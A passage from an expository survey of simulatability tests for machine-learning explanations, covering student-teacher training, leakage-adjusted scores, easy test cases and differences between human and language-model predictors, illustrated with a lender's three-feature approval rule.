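Here, the wording of an explanation matters more than the family it belongs to. For Llama, quoting the top sentence instead of the top word adds 17 points, although both come from the same attribution method. Replacing the top sentence with step-by-step reasoning adds only seven more. The quoted sentence beats the justification for all three models, but the top word does worse than the justification, so these results don't show that rationales beat attributions.

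The common format also discards most of the attribution. For applicant (1,1,0), "the model mainly relied on steady income and low debt" could describe scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 or scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The sentence also omits the baseline and leaves unclear whether the lender needed both facts. If it doesn't help a reader, the scores themselves may be unhelpful, or the format may have removed information she needed.

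Text can also add information that the scores didn't contain. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini include the questions and the first answer but not the passage, although the paper describes the passage as part of the input. If the predictor didn't have the passage, a quoted sentence could help by supplying some of the missing text. A random sentence from the passage improved the predictions for Llama by 4.5 points. The top sentence improved them by 16.9 points, so choosing the sentence by attribution helped, though perhaps because the two questions often concerned the same part of the passage.

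### Training a student

Another way to replace the person is to train a second model to imitate the task model. Pruthi and colleagues call the task model the teacher and its imitator the student. One student learns from inputs and the teacher's predictions, and another also gets explanations during training. Neither gets explanations during the test. With f as the teacher, s as the student trained without explanations and sₑ as the student trained with them, the value of the explanations is:

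value = P(sₑ(x) = f(x)) − P(s(x) = f(x)), for a random new input x

Both terms are agreement rates, but they measure the students' success rather than the explanation's. In the experiments, the teacher classified movie reviews, and the explanations highlighted 10% of the words in each review. Students learned from the explanations either through training that encouraged them to pay attention to the highlighted words or by having to predict the highlighting as well as the classification.

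Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with random highlighting and with a code that marks the first 10% of the words if the prediction is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. The code reveals the prediction but gives no reasons for it. Here are some of the agreement rates for two students: BERT, which learned through its attention, and an LSTM, an older type of network, which predicted the highlighting.

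| Highlighted words | BERT, 1,000 reviews | LSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Code for the prediction | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the test is hard to cheat because the code doesn't beat training without explanations. Their results support this for BERT, which did much worse with the code, but not for the LSTM, which gained 6.3 points from it, nearly as much as the 7.0 it gained from attention weights. Most of the LSTM's improvement therefore probably came from the extra training task rather than the content of the explanations, so the random highlighting is a better baseline than no highlighting.

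The rankings of attribution methods were fairly similar across students and ways of learning, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. They agreed less (0.39) with rankings from tests that remove or keep the highlighted words. LIME came first in those tests but was among the least helpful methods for students, perhaps because LIME is itself fitted to texts with missing words.

Hong and Roth trained students too, and their results differed from those with GPT-5-mini. Training on top sentences changed exact matches by −1.0 points for Llama and 0 for Mistral, although showing the same sentences to GPT-5-mini had added 16.9 and 9.9 points. Step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. But a student that learns to reason step by step may simply become better at answering questions, and so agree more often with any competent teacher.

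The student test is harder to use for the other families. A student given a surrogate could simply copy it, and the student's agreement with the teacher would then just be the surrogate's. Pruthi and colleagues consider the extreme case, an explanation that contains all of the teacher's parameters, and rule it out by allowing only forms that people can understand. A counterfactual would give the student an extra labelled example. If the student learns that the lender approved (1,1,0) and would refuse (1,0,0), it has two decisions instead of one. For a fair comparison, the other students would need an extra decision too.

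### Explanations that give away the answer

If the lender writes "we approved you because of your steady income", anyone can predict the approval without understanding the reason. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in the forward test by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. Their method doesn't work if the evaluator wants to know how well a text explains the prediction it accompanies.

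Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, therefore try to separate the two effects. They count an explanation as leaking if a simulator, the model that makes the predictions, can predict the output from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

adjusted gain = 1/2 × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

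Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 0.2, while the other ten mislead the simulator and have an average gain of −0.1. The ordinary average is 0.17, but the adjusted gain is 0.05.

The adjustment made a large difference for a model that decides how two sentences are related and explains its decisions. Given these explanations, the simulator predicted the model's decisions correctly 93.7% of the time, but the adjusted gain was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator. Human-written explanations had an adjusted gain of 4.3 points on the same task and 14.7 on commonsense questions.

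Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since human explanations often leak. By the simulator's estimate, 97% of those for the sentence task did, and 85% of those for the commonsense questions. But such high rates make the adjusted gain unreliable. If 99 of 100 explanations leak, the remaining one determines half of the score, and if all of them leak, the score is undefined, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leaks can overwhelm the adjustment.

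Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve the problem. Hase and colleagues collected ratings from crowdworkers and found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The ratings didn't correlate well with the adjusted gain.

### Easy cases

A misleading explanation can still improve predictions if the test cases are easy. Suppose the test includes only the applicants (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), and the lender claims to approve anyone with a long credit history. A reader who would otherwise predict two refusals now gets both decisions right, so the false explanation has a gain of 1/2. If the test included all eight applicants, she would get five decisions right, the same number as if she always predicted a refusal, so the gain would be 0.

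Language models make this problem worse because they can often do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers with the help of concept explanations, attributions or rationales. The classifier was wrong in half the test cases, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the class names. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without any information about it.

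Explanations from all three types added little to this. In a test with the professions dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "professor" and "faculty". But both methods had the same average score of 71.2%. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

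*ConSim* (2025), the earlier framework that Poché and colleagues extended, partly solves this by replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1", so the simulator has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. But explanations can then score well by revealing the hidden names. When Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only names the predicted class, it beat every real concept method. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, and testing on more of the task model's errors and on less familiar tasks. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A stronger simulator might use explanations better but also need them less.

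### Does the result depend on who predicts?

Simulators can disagree about the same explanations. In the study by Poché and colleagues, explanations produced small gains with three language models, but the pattern reversed with a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's top sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning remained the best at 17.9. Hong and Roth consider their main conclusion robust. Their results support this for step-by-step reasoning, but the value of the attributions depends heavily on the simulator.

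Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, three of the researchers did the simulator model's task on 600 cases. Whether an explanation helped them had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with whether it helped the model. They were better than the model at predicting people's answers but worse at predicting models' answers.

An evaluator can reply that a test of usefulness should depend on the user because usefulness itself does. This reply is reasonable if the predictor resembles the intended audience. A credit analyst and a first-time applicant may learn different things from the same three scores, so the lender should test the explanation on whichever one will receive it. However, gains are comparable only between explanations tested with the same predictors, inputs and task model. Gains also depend on how well the reader predicts without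 the explanation, since a reader who already predicts seven of the lender's eight decisions can improve by at most 1/8.

### Prediction without the model's own reasons

An explanation can help someone predict a model's behavior without describing how the model works. Hong and Roth asked GPT-5-mini to predict a model's answers after reading step-by-step reasoning from either that model or a different one. On average, the model's own reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 21.5 points, and another model's reasoning raised it by 19.6. About nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning contains mostly information about the task and a smaller amount specific to the model.

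One of their examples shows how this can happen. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. After reading in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini changed its prediction from a made-up date to "no answer", which was correct. Any careful reader of the passage could have pointed out the mismatch.

Evaluators can make the test more demanding by choosing inputs for which rival reasons lead to different predictions. For example, if low debt and a long credit history always go together, only an invented applicant such as (1,0,1) can show which of the two a lender uses. This works only if the evaluator thinks of the rival reason. No input can separate rivals that make the same decision for every possible applicant, as the tree and the weighted sum do for the lender's rule.
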